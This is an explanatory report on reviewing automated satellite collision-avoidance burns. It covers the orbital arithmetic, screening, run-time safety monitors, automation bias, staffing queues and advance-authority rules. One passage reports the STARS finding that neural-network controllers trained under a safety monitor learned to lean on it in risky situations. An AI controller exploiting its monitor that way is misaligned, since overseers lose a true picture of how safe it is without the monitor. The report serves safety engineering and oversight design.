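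The two results will rarely agree exactly. A 25% difference may come from a shortcut in one of the programs, and doubling the assumed size of the objects multiplies the collision probability by four. If the results differ by a factor of ten or more, the inputs probably differ, and the reviewer should find out which ones before approving the manoeuvre. It also helps to write down the second result before looking at the system's, because reviewers can easily stop searching for mistakes once the numbers look alike.

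### The burn's effect on the miss distance

A person can check the main effect of a burn with a pocket calculator. A satellite that speeds up by Δ*v* along its direction of flight climbs into a slightly larger orbit. For a nearly circular orbit, the average radius grows by the fraction 2Δ*v*/*v*, where *v* is the orbital speed. By Kepler's third law, the time for one orbit grows by one and a half times that fraction, which is 3Δ*v*/*v*. The satellite therefore arrives later on every orbit, and because it travels at speed *v*, the delay puts it behind its old position by

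shift ≈ 3 × Δ*v* × *t*

where *t* is the time since the burn. The shift is opposite to the burn. Speeding up makes the satellite late, and slowing down makes it early.

After a forward burn of 1 cm per second in a 95-minute orbit, the satellite falls about 170 m behind its old position in one orbit and about 1,370 m behind in eight. The formula holds for whole orbits. In between, the satellite also swings ahead and behind by up to about 36 m. It is slightly ahead of its old position for the first 19 minutes, so a burn made that soon before the close approach is mostly useless for changing the arrival time.

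The proposed burn shifts the satellite by 3 × 0.0022 × 45,600, or about 300 m. When two orbits cross at a right angle, about 71% of the shift adds to the miss distance, because the other satellite is moving too. The miss distance therefore grows by about 213 m, to 413 m. This lowers the collision probability to 1 in a million, so the plan passes.

The same calculation shows the effect of a late approval. The third column of the next table shows the burn that would still achieve a 300 m shift. The last column shows the collision probability if the satellite makes the original burn late, assuming the uncertainty stays at 100 m.

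| Time of burn before closest approach | Shift from 1 cm/s | Burn needed for 300 m | Probability with the original 2.2 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 orbits (12 h 40 min) | 1,370 m | 2.2 mm/s | 1 in a million |
| 4 orbits (6 h 20 min) | 680 m | 4.4 mm/s | 5 in 100,000 |
| 2 orbits (3 h 10 min) | 340 m | 8.8 mm/s | 2 in 10,000 |
| 1 orbit (1 h 35 min) | 170 m | 17.5 mm/s | 4 in 10,000 |

If a burn planned for eight orbits before closest approach is delayed until one orbit before, it has to be eight times as large to produce the same shift. If nobody resizes it, it produces only an eighth of that shift. The required burn grows slowly at first, rising by 14% between eight orbits and seven, but it doubles between two orbits and one. An operator can calculate the latest time for a burn, in seconds before closest approach, by dividing the required shift by three times the largest burn it is willing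 to make. With a limit of 1 cm per second, the 300 m shift needs 10,000 seconds, so the satellite must burn at least 2 hours and 47 minutes before closest approach. The operator has to approve the burn earlier than that, to leave time for sending the commands.

The calculation also reveals a burn in the wrong direction. The operator's satellite is due second, so it has to arrive later, which requires speeding up. A sign error, or reasoning as if the satellite were a car, would lead someone to slow it down instead. The satellite would then arrive 300 m early, which would shrink the miss distance from 200 m to about 13 m and raise the collision probability from 7 in 10,000 with no manoeuvre to about 1 in 200.

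A burn in the right direction can still fail if the satellites meet almost head-on. Arriving late then hardly changes the miss distance, because the other satellite passes a moment later along nearly the same line. At a crossing angle of 170 degrees, only about 9% of the shift adds to the miss distance, so the proposed burn would add 26 m and leave the collision probability at about 4 in 10,000. The satellite needs to change height instead. A burn half an orbit beforehand raises or lowers it at the meeting point by about 36 m for each centimetre per second, so a height change of 213 m takes nearly 6 cm per second. A reviewer who knows only the simple formula would approve the wrong plan, so the check should end with a full calculation of the new miss distance and collision probability.

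Thrusters also introduce errors, but ESA's typical error of 1.5% would change the 300 m shift by less than 5 m, which makes no practical difference. Pavanello and colleagues still say an automated design method needs four properties: robustness to thrust errors, fuel efficiency, low computing demands and reliable results. There is much less room for thrust errors when a burn has to take the satellite between two nearby objects.

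### New conjunctions and the other operator

After a burn made to avoid one conjunction, the satellite keeps drifting from its old path. A burn of 2.2 mm per second adds 570 m of drift every day, or about 4 km in a week. The screening therefore has to cover several days after the burn, and any later burn that returns the satellite to its slot needs its own screening.

The US Office of Space Commerce screens planned trajectories on demand through its traffic service, TraCSS, so an operator can test a manoeuvre before committing to it. If an operator instead relies on the military's screening runs, which happen every eight hours, and allows the 16 hours NASA recommends, the plan for a burn eight orbits before closest approach must be ready about 29 hours before that approach. Three or four new CDMs may arrive between then and the encounter, and each can make the screened plan out of date. Faster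 screening therefore improves safety partly by letting the operator decide later, with better data.

A screening result is reliable only if the submitted file correctly describes the satellite's planned path. Starlink's screening service automatically rejects a file if it covers less than 42 seconds or more than 21 days, puts the satellite below the Earth's surface, or gives it a speed above 70 km per second. The file must also contain at least six future positions and velocities and use a supported time system. Starlink calls these minimal requirements and recommends files that span several days. A file with the burn in the wrong direction would still meet the requirements. So would a file that is labelled UTC but uses GPS time, which runs 18 seconds ahead. At orbital speed, that error shifts the satellite's predicted position by about 137 km. The reviewer needs to check that the screened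 path starts from the satellite's tracked position and includes the proposed burn.

The other satellite's ephemeris file needs the same attention. Starlink's *Best Practices* advises operators to publish a new ephemeris at every contact with the ground, if possible, so an old file is a warning sign. It is also a warning sign if the satellite often strays from the path its files predict.

If the other operator has not published a plan, the reviewer can still test the proposed burn against what the other satellite is most likely to do. In the example, it might stay on course, which gives a miss distance of 413 m, or it might also speed up by 2.2 mm per second, which brings the distance back to 200 m. The second possibility is a reason to call the other operator. If nobody answers, a larger burn could provide some protection, but it would take the satellite further from the path other operators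 expect.

### Cost, commands and confirmation

For a single small burn, fuel usually matters less than lost service, for example when a satellite has to turn away from its target to point its thruster. The fuel figures still help reviewers find mistakes. If the formula gives 2.2 mm per second and the plan specifies 2 cm per second, the reviewer should find out why. There may be a good reason, such as a second object nearby, or somebody may have entered the wrong units.

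A correct plan can still be turned into wrong commands. The safest test is to calculate the satellite's path from the finished command file and compare it with the path that passed screening. If the file contained 2.2 cm per second instead of 2.2 mm per second, the satellite would move about 3 km instead of 300 m. It would certainly avoid the original object, but its actual path would be 2.7 km from the one that was screened. A reviewer who looked only at the original conjunction would see an excellent result. An 18-second error in the start time of the burn would change the shift by only about 12 cm.

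The reviewer should check the direction of the burn separately, because a satellite can carry out the right burn while pointing the wrong way. The reviewer should confirm that the command file includes the turn to the correct direction, that the satellite has time to complete it, and that the thruster is available. Checking the thruster requires the satellite's own reports about its condition.

Tracking after the burn shows whether it worked. After one orbit, the satellite in the example should be about 38 m behind where it would otherwise have been, which a good navigation receiver on board can detect. An outside tracker with an error of 50 m would need about three orbits before the shift was twice as large as the error. In the five orbits left, a burn of 3.5 mm per second could still produce the 300 m shift if the thruster had failed to fire, or 7 mm per second if it had fired in the wrong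 direction. An operator that approves the manoeuvre so late that its only burn comes one orbit before the close approach uses more fuel and has no time to correct a mistake.

### A filter between the planner and the thruster

Few operators could give a person time to do all this for every burn. Pavanello and colleagues expect that requiring a human in the loop will soon become economically and practically unsustainable. *Space AI* observes that many current and planned missions already exceed what people can manage through continuous oversight alone, and lists verifying autonomous decisions as an open problem. Older routines for managing risk suited an environment that changed slowly. When satellites manoeuvre constantly and software makes the choices, the operator still needs people to test the software's output and report errors to its designers.

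Run-time assurance can automate part of the check. A simple monitor program sits between a complicated controller and the thruster, letting safe commands through and changing or blocking the rest. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, describe the controller as a black box and the monitor as a white box, whose workings are fully known. Engineers have to verify the monitor thoroughly, which is far easier than proving that a neural network will always issue safe commands. Hobbs and Li consider this the most likely route to certifying advanced controllers in the near term.

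The US Air Force Research Laboratory tried this kind of check in a three-year programme, Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS). *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that steers a satellite around another one to inspect it. A monitor checks each action against 14 safety constraints on the satellite's motion, power, temperature and distance from other objects.

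For most constraints, the monitor uses a barrier function, *h*. It is positive while the satellite is safe and zero at the limit. The monitor requires that

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant. The satellite may approach the limit, but it must do so more slowly the closer it gets. Suppose the limit is 100 m from the other object, *h* is the remaining distance to that limit, and α is 0.01 per second. At 300 m from the object the satellite may close in at 2 m per second, and at 150 m at only 0.5 m per second. A thruster changes the speed and only gradually the distance, so a practical constraint also has to allow for braking. Among all the actions that satisfy the constraints, the monitor picks the one closest to what the network requested. Some limits, such as total fuel use, don't fit this form, and for those the system switches to a backup controller.

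The human operator is on the loop. The display shows the satellite's state, the action the network selected and the action the monitor allowed. Comparing the two actions is useful because frequent interventions by the monitor suggest that the network is performing poorly or that conditions have changed. The operator can choose another trained network, change the safety limits, or send scripted commands that override the automation.

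Hobbs and colleagues also found that networks trained with the monitor in place learned to depend on it in risky situations, instead of avoiding those situations, unless the reward penalised each intervention. A network that looks safe when tested with its monitor may therefore be unsafe without it. The operator should count interventions during testing and treat a high number as a failure, even if the satellite never crosses a limit.

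STARS used simulated satellites at close quarters, which is a different task from avoiding a fast-moving object twelve hours ahead, but the idea could carry over fairly easily. A monitor could reject any burn that exceeds a set size, reduces the predicted miss distance, or follows a path that has not passed screening. These rules would catch the minus sign and the wrong units, but not an error in the other object's position, because the monitor and the planner would both use the same position.

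In collision avoidance, unlike in an inspection, changing a burn can also make a published path wrong. This happens if the monitor trims the burn after the operator has published the path. If the monitor rejects the burn instead, the satellite stays on its old path and does not avoid the collision. A sensible design would alert a person in either case, early enough to make a new plan.

Military aviation offers the best record of such a monitor in service. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter watches the aircraft's path and pulls it up if the pilot is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and Li report that it has been credited with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft since 2014. It uses no machine learning, and it checks a human instead of a program. Its designers made it act later than a pilot would, so that it seldom interferes with a pilot who is still in control. If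 a satellite operator copied this delay and left the burn until the last orbit, the burn would have to be much larger.

### Whether people catch errors

A human check is useful only if the reviewer finds faults. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's recommendation, or to assume that all is well when it gives no alarm, without looking for evidence to the contrary. A reviewer affected by it might approve a burn in the wrong direction because the software has been right many times before. A person who has only watched the system may also lose situation awareness, meaning they don't know what is happening, why, or what will come next, and so can't take over quickly. Skills also decay when software does all the work for months and nobody practises designing a burn.

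In *Human Factors for Space Operators*, Stilwell, Quakenbush and colleagues apply lessons from air traffic control to satellite operations. They warn that complacency becomes a risk when people move from taking part in a process to monitoring it. Monotonous or partly automated tasks also cause more mental fatigue than demanding ones. Radar operators in the Second World War became less likely to notice a signal the longer they had been on watch. People who normally sleep at night are least alert from roughly three to five in the morning, and their alertness dips again twelve hours later. Collision warnings arrive around the clock, so the people who approve manoeuvres will sometimes have to make decisions at those hours.

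This evidence is relevant, but most of it concerns people who watch for a rare signal. A reviewer who works through a prepared plan has more to do and may stay more alert, but still sees mostly correct plans. If one plan in 1,000 has a serious fault and a reviewer checks 20 in a shift, a fault turns up about once in 50 shifts. A reviewer who approved every plan could therefore appear to be doing good work for weeks at a time.

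A second person can catch an error in the first person's judgement. In *Bridging the Gap*, Goldberg and Waltz describe a collision alert delayed by a ground system. A tired senior analyst underestimates it, but a junior colleague checks the trajectory and speaks up, and the satellite moves in time. Goldberg and Waltz call the example real but do not identify the satellite, the operator or the date, so it is better evidence of how a second check could work than of how often it does. They recommend the kind of training that airlines introduced after two airliners collided on a runway at Tenerife in 1977. It teaches crews to cross-check each other and junior members to contradict senior ones. A second person who merely confirmed that the first had signed would not provide this benefit.

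People can also trust a system too little. Hobbs and Li write that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly after it makes a mistake. They may switch off a system that raises too many false alarms. In a study of the automatic ground collision system, one pilot said that a single mistake would probably make pilots turn it off. Because nearly all of a cautious fleet's burns respond to false alarms, its reviewers may also begin to reject burns too readily, and they could reject one that was needed to avoid a collision.

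#### Two studies of ship's officers

The closest recent experiment on reviewing an avoidance manoeuvre involved ships. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) gave four experienced deck officers explanations that compared the proposed route with the original route and one alternative. The planner scores each route on several objectives, such as collision risk, compliance with traffic rules and departure from the planned course. For each comparison, the software finds the objective on which the proposed route improves most and states the difference in a short sentence, for example how much further away the other ship will pass.

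The four officers each watched four simulated encounters and accepted or declined the system's proposal in each. They accepted 12 of the 16 times. All of them accepted in both simple encounters, which involved a single other ship. Three officers declined in one of the two encounters with several ships, and one declined in the other.

The three officers who declined the same proposal wanted to talk to the other ships and then choose a route that broke one of the traffic rules. Their solution may have been better, but the study did not score the decisions, so there is no way to tell. It also had no comparison group without explanations, and the officers could pause and rewind the video. The simulator gave the system the other ships' exact positions. The results show that people will sometimes reject an automated plan, but not whether explanations help them reject faulty ones.

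In a questionnaire, the officers said the explanations helped them understand the system. They were less sure that the explanations gave enough information for a decision, and their answers suggested that the explanations added to the workload. One officer ignored the explanation in the first encounter because the route on the screen was clear enough. Another thought explanations could speed up reactions when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations on request, and caution that some of the praise may reflect the system's novelty.

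A satellite reviewer could use the same kind of comparison, showing the collision probability with no burn, with the proposed burn and with the same burn made late. The reviewer could then quickly see whether the burn is worthwhile and whether approval is urgent. But the numbers would come from the planner, so the reviewer would still need the second calculation.

Another maritime study, *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026), collected 66 completed responses from maritime professionals and students. About half were captains or officers in charge of a watch. Respondents judged a clear encounter and a more crowded one, before and after seeing a simulated assistant's recommendation. Their trust hardly differed between the two encounters, and most disagreed that the assistant had changed what they intended to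 do.

Several respondents worried about over-reliance and loss of skill. One wrote that "Junior officers no longer learn to judge traffic situations by their own". The concern is plausible, but the survey did not measure it. The assistant was also right every time, so the survey could not show how respondents would handle a wrong recommendation. Hobbs and colleagues left operator tests of the STARS display to future work, and Stilwell and colleagues base their argument on other professions. A satellite operator has to measure for itself how often its reviewers catch bad burns, because none of this evidence provides that rate.

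### More than a signature

Maritimt's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* quotes Professor Sætren, who manages the Arctic Safety Centre in Svalbard, as saying that meaningful control is "not just a symbolic emergency button". She says it requires authority, awareness of the situation, time and a genuine ability to intervene. For a satellite burn, an operator can arrange each of these, and an outsider can examine them later.

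The reviewer must finish before the commands for the burn have to be sent. If the latest useful time for the burn is 2 hours and 47 minutes before closest approach and sending the commands takes an hour, a plan that reaches the reviewer four hours before closest approach leaves 13 minutes for review. That may be enough to check for a wrong direction or wrong units, but not to obtain new tracking data. The operator should therefore record when the reviewer received each plan as well as when they approved it. Hundreds of approvals made within a few seconds of receiving the plans would show that nobody was checking them.

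To have authority over a manoeuvre, a reviewer must be able to reject the plan without proving it wrong. The reviewer also needs a prepared alternative, such as a larger burn at the next opportunity. Without one, the only choice is between a doubtful burn and no burn, and a reviewer under pressure will probably approve the burn. The operator must decide in advance what the satellite does if no answer comes, since the reviewer may be asleep or the connection may fail.

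The reviewer should have enough evidence to reach an answer before seeing the system's. Mashiku and colleagues want any machine-learning tool to explain its reasoning clearly enough for operators to validate its recommendations against their established procedures. An operator can also hide the recommendation at first. The reviewer then gets the positions, covariances and crossing angle, and estimates the direction and rough size of the burn before opening the plan. The estimate takes a few minutes with the along-track formula. It also exercises a skill that reviewers would not practise if they only approved plans.

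Planted faults would test whether reviewers' checks work. The operator would occasionally give a reviewer a plan with a reversed burn, an old covariance or a mismatched command file, and a safeguard would prevent the plan from reaching a satellite. One such plan a week is probably far more than a reviewer would meet in real work, so the test also makes reviewers less likely to assume that every plan is sound. If a reviewer catches 30 out of 30, the operator can be 95% confident that the reviewer's miss rate is below about 10%. At one plan a week, this takes seven months for one reviewer, though a team gets a combined figure sooner. The test should also include plans that ought to be approved, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted fault but leave the satellite in danger.

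## Deciding which manoeuvres need a person's approval

Some warnings come too late for a careful check. SpaceX makes this argument in its January 2026 account of its Stargaze tracking service, based on the late-2025 event.

### Five hours before closest approach

Five hours before its closest approach to a Starlink satellite, another operator's satellite manoeuvred without notice, cutting the predicted miss distance from about 9,000 m to about 60 m. The operator was not sharing an ephemeris, and before the manoeuvre SpaceX had put the collision probability at zero. Stargaze detected the change, and the Starlink satellite planned a burn within an hour. SpaceX says that less frequent tracking, slower screening or a need for human approval might have prevented this response.

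This account comes from the company and omits the exact date, the other satellite's name, the new collision probability and the size of the burn, so outsiders can't check it. Breaking Defense's *SpaceX unveils ‘Stargaze’ space tracking system* (2026) describes a December 2025 scare in which a Chinese satellite made an unannounced manoeuvre, but does not show that this was the same event. The pass that SpaceX publicly complained about that month seems to be a different event, because it involved a newly launched satellite and the tracking data came too late for an avoidance burn.

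Whether requiring approval would have defeated the response depends on how long approval took. Suppose Stargaze needed half an hour to detect the manoeuvre and the Starlink satellite needed an hour to plan its burn. That leaves three and a half hours. The along-track formula gives a burn of about 2.6 cm per second to move the satellite 1 km along its orbit in that time. A ten-minute review would have raised this only to 2.8 cm per second. Taking two hours to wake somebody and get an answer would have raised it to about 6 cm per second and left less than one orbit to correct a mistake. Starlink satellites use electric thrusters, which leave less time for approval. ESA notes that these take much longer to complete a manoeuvre, so the operator has to start earlier, when the conjunction is less certain.

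The event is therefore good evidence against slow approval, but weak evidence against approval by somebody already at a desk. A late answer probably would not have led to a collision either. For a predicted miss of 60 m and a combined size of 10 m, the simplified formula gives a collision probability of at most about 1 in 100, whatever the uncertainty, though that is still 100 times the customary manoeuvre threshold.

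Fast tracking was at least as important as automation here, because without it nobody would have known there was a manoeuvre to approve. SpaceX opened Stargaze to outside operators free of charge on 25 August 2026, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026). A team that approves its manoeuvres manually could now get a similar warning about as early. But it may not get one for every object, because Stargaze does not track everything in the public radar catalogues, according to SpaceX's documentation.

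### Cost, delay and attention

Starlink satellites make about 1,140 manoeuvres a day. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take 190 staff-hours a day, or 24 eight-hour shifts. If each reviewer worked 220 days a year, SpaceX would need about 40 of them, or roughly one for every 250 satellites. A company of its size could surely afford to hire that many.

Each manoeuvre is a greater burden for small operators. Pultarova's 2021 article *Artificial intelligence is learning how to dodge space junk in orbit* reports that ESA moved one of its 20 satellites in low orbit about every two weeks. There were at least five times as many close approaches as manoeuvres, and each approach required several specialists to be on call around the clock for several days. ESA also had to book extra ground-station passes and sometimes stop collecting scientific data. By then, ESA had automated everything that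 would otherwise have kept an expert awake all night, but ESA's Holger Krag considered the go/no-go decision the hardest part to automate.

Delay is a harder problem for a large fleet, because manoeuvres don't arrive evenly. Eight reviewers on duty at all times would supply 192 hours of work a day, just above the 190 needed. But if plans arrive at random and reviews vary around an average of ten minutes, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of more than an hour and a half. With ten reviewers on duty, the average wait falls to about two minutes. An operator can remove most of the delay on an ordinary day by paying for extra reviewers who will sometimes be idle.

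A solar storm would overwhelm even ten reviewers. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit manoeuvred during the three days of the May 2024 storm, to hold their orbits against the extra drag. If half of the Starlink fleet did the same now and every burn needed approval, the load would be about 2.4 times the usual. Even at twice the usual load, ten reviewers would fall behind by 35 plans an hour, and after six hours a new plan would wait three and a half hours. Position errors can reach several kilometres during a storm, so plans would also go out of date fastest when the queue was longest.

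Each reviewer would see 48 plans in a shift, nearly all of them correct. If one plan in 1,000 had a serious fault, a reviewer would meet one about every 21 shifts, and people are poor at spotting rare faults in a system that is usually right. Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue but does little to improve their attention, because each of them then sees faults even less often. Reviewing harmless plans also takes time away from the few conjunctions with old data or an operator who doesn't answer.

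The workload will probably grow. Pultarova (2026) reports that SpaceX has applied to expand its fleet to 100,000 satellites, about ten times the present number. If everything else in orbit stayed the same, the 24 daily shifts would become about 240. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, says that doubling the satellites in a shell roughly quadruples the pairs that could meet. If other operators' fleets also grew tenfold, the number of shifts could approach 2,400. Sgobba wants companies to tell regulators before launch how many avoidance manoeuvres they expect and whether their satellites have enough fuel and automation to make them. An operator that promised human approval could state its staffing in the same filing.

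### When approval adds risk

Approval prevents harm when the reviewer catches a faulty plan, and causes harm when a good plan comes too late. Let *f* be the share of plans with a serious fault and *c* the share of those faults that the reviewer catches. Let *k* be the number of times riskier a faulty burn is than no burn, and *q* the share of approvals that come too late. If a late approval means no burn, and the operator corrects every fault in time once a reviewer has caught it, approval reduces the total risk only when

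*f* × *c* × *k* > *q*

In the example where a sign error reversed the burn, the collision probability rose from 7 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200, so *k* is about 7. If one plan in 1,000 is faulty and a reviewer catches 90% of the faulty plans, the left side is about 0.6%. An approval desk that missed its deadline more than once in 160 cases would then do more harm than good.

The 22 cases in which SpaceX's system failed to reduce the risk as intended amount to about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres. An approval desk that missed its deadline in 1% of cases would add about 2,070 failures in the same half-year. However, most of the conjunctions were very unlikely to end in a collision. At the average probability of 1 in a million assumed earlier, the added failures would cause about 0.002 collisions. Almost all the danger would come from a few high-risk cases, which an operator could send to the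 front of the queue.

The formula also helps to decide which manoeuvres need a person's approval. Approval is most useful when there is plenty of time to review the burn and either faults are common or a faulty burn could do unusual damage. It is least useful for a small burn from a well-tested planner, or when the warning comes late.

No approval rule can remove the risk that remains after a correct burn. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that a manoeuvre reduces the collision probability to about 1 in a million. SpaceX will have made a million avoidance manoeuvres by as early as June 2027, so Lewis expects the remaining risks to add up. If each manoeuvre left a risk of exactly 1 in a million, the chance of at least one collision would be 63%. That seems high for Starlink, because SpaceX's threshold for manoeuvring is 3 in 10 million,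 so a satellite left with a risk of 1 in a million would normally have to move again. If every manoeuvre reduced the risk only to that threshold, the chance of at least one collision over a million manoeuvres would be about 26%.

### What the CRASH Clock measures

A power cut, a software fault or a backlog could stop an operator from approving any manoeuvres. The CRASH (Collision Realization And Significant Harm) Clock is based on a more extreme case, in which all satellites in low Earth orbit stop manoeuvring at once and nobody can control which way they point. Its value is the expected time until two tracked objects come close enough that they might collide. Thiele and colleagues introduced it as an indicator of how much safety in orbit depends on error-free operations.

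The calculation treats objects in orbit much like the molecules of a gas. It divides low Earth orbit into shells 1 km thick and assumes that the objects in each shell move at random. For satellites meeting other satellites in a shell of volume *V*, the expected number of possible collisions per unit of time is

Γ = ½ *n*² *A* *v* *V*

where *n* is the number of satellites per unit of volume, *A* is the target area that one presents to another, and *v* is their average relative speed. The factor of ½ avoids counting each pair twice. Thiele and colleagues work an example for the crowded region around 550 km, treated as a single shell 30 km thick. With two satellites in every 10 million cubic kilometres, a target area of 300 m² and a relative speed of 10 km per second, the rate is about 0.09 a day, or one possible collision every 11 days. Adding the rates for all shells and all types of object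 gives the total for low Earth orbit. The clock is 1 divided by that total.

The result depends heavily on the target area. The standard version counts an approach within 10 m between two satellites or rocket bodies, within 5 m between one of these and a piece of debris, and within 10 cm between two pieces of debris. Ten metres is more than the average size of many satellites, but a large Starlink satellite is about 29 m long with its solar panels. Two randomly oriented thin rods of that length typically touch if their centres pass within about 9 m. If 4.8 m and 2.4 m replace the 10 m and 5 m distances for encounters that involve satellites, the value for June 2025 rises from 5.5 days to about 23 days.

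Thiele and colleagues also simulated the orbits using the satellites' actual positions. The simulated rates of close approaches agreed with the formula to within a factor of two, so the assumption of random motion does not seem to distort the result much.

The clock's value has fallen quickly. The values below come from their paper and the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page. The last column is 1 − exp(−*t*/τ), where τ is the clock's value and *t* is one day.

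| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance of a possible collision within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
| 1 January 2022 | 26 days | 4% |
| 25 June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| 26 January 2026 | 3.8 days | 23% |
| 20 March 2026 | 3.0 days | 28% |
| 4 May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

Press accounts have misstated these figures. Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions* applied the 17% to "the average satellite". That figure is the chance of one possible collision anywhere in low Earth orbit, so the daily chance for a typical satellite would be only a few in 100,000. Live Science's *Orbiting satellites could start crashing into one another* gave a figure of 2.8 days, which came from an early version of the calculation. Thiele and colleagues later revised the value for June 2025 to 5.5 days. By the revised method, the clock fell from 5.5 days to the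 latest value of 2.5 in under a year. Comparing the latest value with the old 2.8 hides most of that fall.

The clock covers only the first collision. Many readers also took it as a countdown to Kessler syndrome, a runaway chain in which debris from each collision causes further collisions. Thiele told The Brighter Side of News, in *Researchers believe a satellite crash could happen in 5.5 days*, that the work makes no such claim. Such a chain would take decades or more to build up.

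The clock assumes that every operator stops both avoidance burns and the routine burns that hold satellites in their assigned slots, so it does not compare automated satellites with satellites that wait for approval. The region around 550 km, which Starlink dominates, contributed roughly half of the total rate in June 2025, and Starlink's slots keep its own satellites apart there as long as the routine burns continue. If SpaceX stopped only its avoidance burns for a day, the risk would therefore be much lower than the clock indicates. But if satellites could not make an avoidance burn without an answer from the approval desk, a failure at the desk would stop avoidance across the whole fleet, so the operator has to choose a safer default in advance.

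### Approving a class in advance

Oktenli proposes a middle course in his September 2026 essay. He divides collision avoidance into three layers, which he thinks operators should never merge. The evidence layer estimates where the objects are and how uncertain those estimates are. The decision layer compares the options, including their timing, how much they would disrupt the mission and the risk that would remain. The authority layer determines which kinds of manoeuvre the system may start by itself, under what conditions, and who can veto, widen or end that permission.

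Oktenli is concerned that software can merge the layers without anyone noticing. If the program that compares a collision probability with a threshold may also carry out the burn, an engineer who changes the threshold also changes what the fleet is allowed to do, perhaps without realising it. In his scheme, a change like SpaceX's move to a stricter threshold would need decisions about both authority and acceptable risk.

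The three layers are Oktenli's own proposal, though some press reports credit them to ESA. He cites ESA for narrower points, such as the collision probability at which its teams start preparing a manoeuvre. *CREAM*, ESA's account of its automation programme, gives the programme's aims as a lighter workload, fewer false alerts and a shorter response time.

Oktenli wants people to approve a class of manoeuvres in advance, within stated limits, because requiring a person to approve every small correction could itself create danger in large fleets. His example is a small, reversible adjustment that keeps a satellite in its place. He doesn't say outright that avoidance burns qualify, but a burn of a few millimetres per second has much the same effect. An opposite burn can stop the drift and return the satellite to its slot, though this uses a little fuel and requires another round of screening.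 Larger changes of course, manoeuvres near protected regions, significant interruptions of service and cases of ambiguous intent would require stronger evidence, coordination or a fresh decision by a person.

He adds a principle he calls authority contraction. The machine should be allowed to do less when the data get older, the covariance gets worse, models give conflicting results, nobody knows whether the other object can manoeuvre, or the operators can't reach each other. A shortage of time alone should not give it more freedom. The system could still watch, ask for more tracking and prepare options, or carry out the safest response that people had already approved for poor data.

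*Beyond Do No Harm*, an interview published by the space-technology company Kratos, proposes attaching legal consequences to advance approval. Each operator would register what its system may do, and a protective manoeuvre within those limits would be valid without real-time approval. The operator could not later disown the consequences. It would risk liability if it claimed too much authority, and would put its satellites at a disadvantage in dealings with others if it claimed too little. No such register exists for satellites, so for now these limits are internal company rules.

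People can also approve a specific plan early and leave the final decision for later. SpaceNews describes work in the CREAM programme on uploading manoeuvre plans in advance and on emergency routes for sending commands. A reviewer could approve a burn a day ahead, on condition that the collision probability is still above the threshold two hours before it. This works for conjunctions that develop over several days.

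### The rule and the Stargaze event

An early plan would not have helped in the Stargaze event, because nobody had a reason to prepare a burn until the last five hours. Only approving a whole class of manoeuvres could have covered it.

It is less clear whether Oktenli's rule would have allowed the burn. The latest data were fresh, which is a reason to trust them. But the other satellite had just made an unannounced manoeuvre and might make another, and its operator was not sharing its plans. Oktenli lists these as reasons to reduce the machine's authority. He also wants stronger evidence, coordination or a fresh human decision when intent is ambiguous, as it certainly was after the unexplained change of course. On a strict reading of the rule, the Starlink satellite should have waited for a person to decide.

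Oktenli's exception, which allows the safest response already approved for poor data, leads to the opposite answer. If SpaceX's staff had already approved late burns that increase the miss distance and create no new conjunction, the satellite could have acted at once. The exception has to take priority here, or the rule would prevent a protective burn when the satellite needed one. Oktenli does not say whether the exception or the rest of the rule takes priority, so an operator that adopted his rule would have to decide that beforehand.

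The operator would also have to decide how much safety margin such a burn needs. If the orbits crossed at a right angle and the other satellite burned along its direction of flight, it must have changed speed by more than 20 cm per second to cut the miss distance by almost 9,000 m in five hours. A second burn of that size three hours before closest approach could have moved the satellite by more than 7 km, and no small avoidance burn can guarantee safety against that much movement. The operator's best available response is to make the avoidance burn, publish the new path immediately and keep tracking the other satellite.

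SpaceX's recorded failures show the opposite danger, that a system with poor data may do nothing. Of the 16 failures among the newer Gen 2 satellites, 11 came from inconsistent radar predictions for objects that were mostly coasting, according to SpaceX's July 2026 report. Five of those involved RBSP A, a poorly tracked object with long booms on an elongated orbit. SpaceX does not say whether an earlier burn based on the poor data would have helped. But a rule that only restricts when the system may act could leave more cases like these without a burn. Each such rule therefore needs to include an approved response, even if it is only an urgent request for tracking and a call to a person.

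### Approval, default and veto for each class

The table applies these ideas to six kinds of manoeuvre. The last column lists the parts that come from a source. The rest illustrates how an operator could fill the gaps, and no agency or company has adopted the whole scheme.

| Manoeuvre | Approval needed | If nobody answers | Who can veto | Sourced parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine: a small burn within set limits | None for each burn; people approve the limits | The satellite burns | The controller on duty | Advance approval of small corrections (Oktenli); a controller's veto (SpaceX's practice in 2021) |
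| Large: beyond those limits | A trained reviewer | The best burn within the routine limits, if it lowers the risk | The mission's manager | Stronger evidence, coordination or a fresh decision (Oktenli) |
| Near a crewed craft | A reviewer, after contact with the craft's controllers | The uncrewed satellite makes a burn agreed on in advance | The craft's controllers | Extra care near protected regions (Oktenli); the Starlink satellite moves (NASA–SpaceX agreement) |
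| Disputed responsibility | Both operators agree on who moves | The operator named in a standing rule moves | Each operator, for its own satellite | SpaceX moves if it can't reach the other operator (SpaceX) |
| Degraded data | A reviewer, unless the burn is on a list approved for poor data | The safest burn on that list, or more tracking if none fits | The controller on duty | Narrower authority and a response approved in advance (Oktenli) |
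| Too late for approval | None; people approve emergency limits | The satellite burns | The controller on duty, if a command can still arrive in time | A burn planned without approval (SpaceX) |

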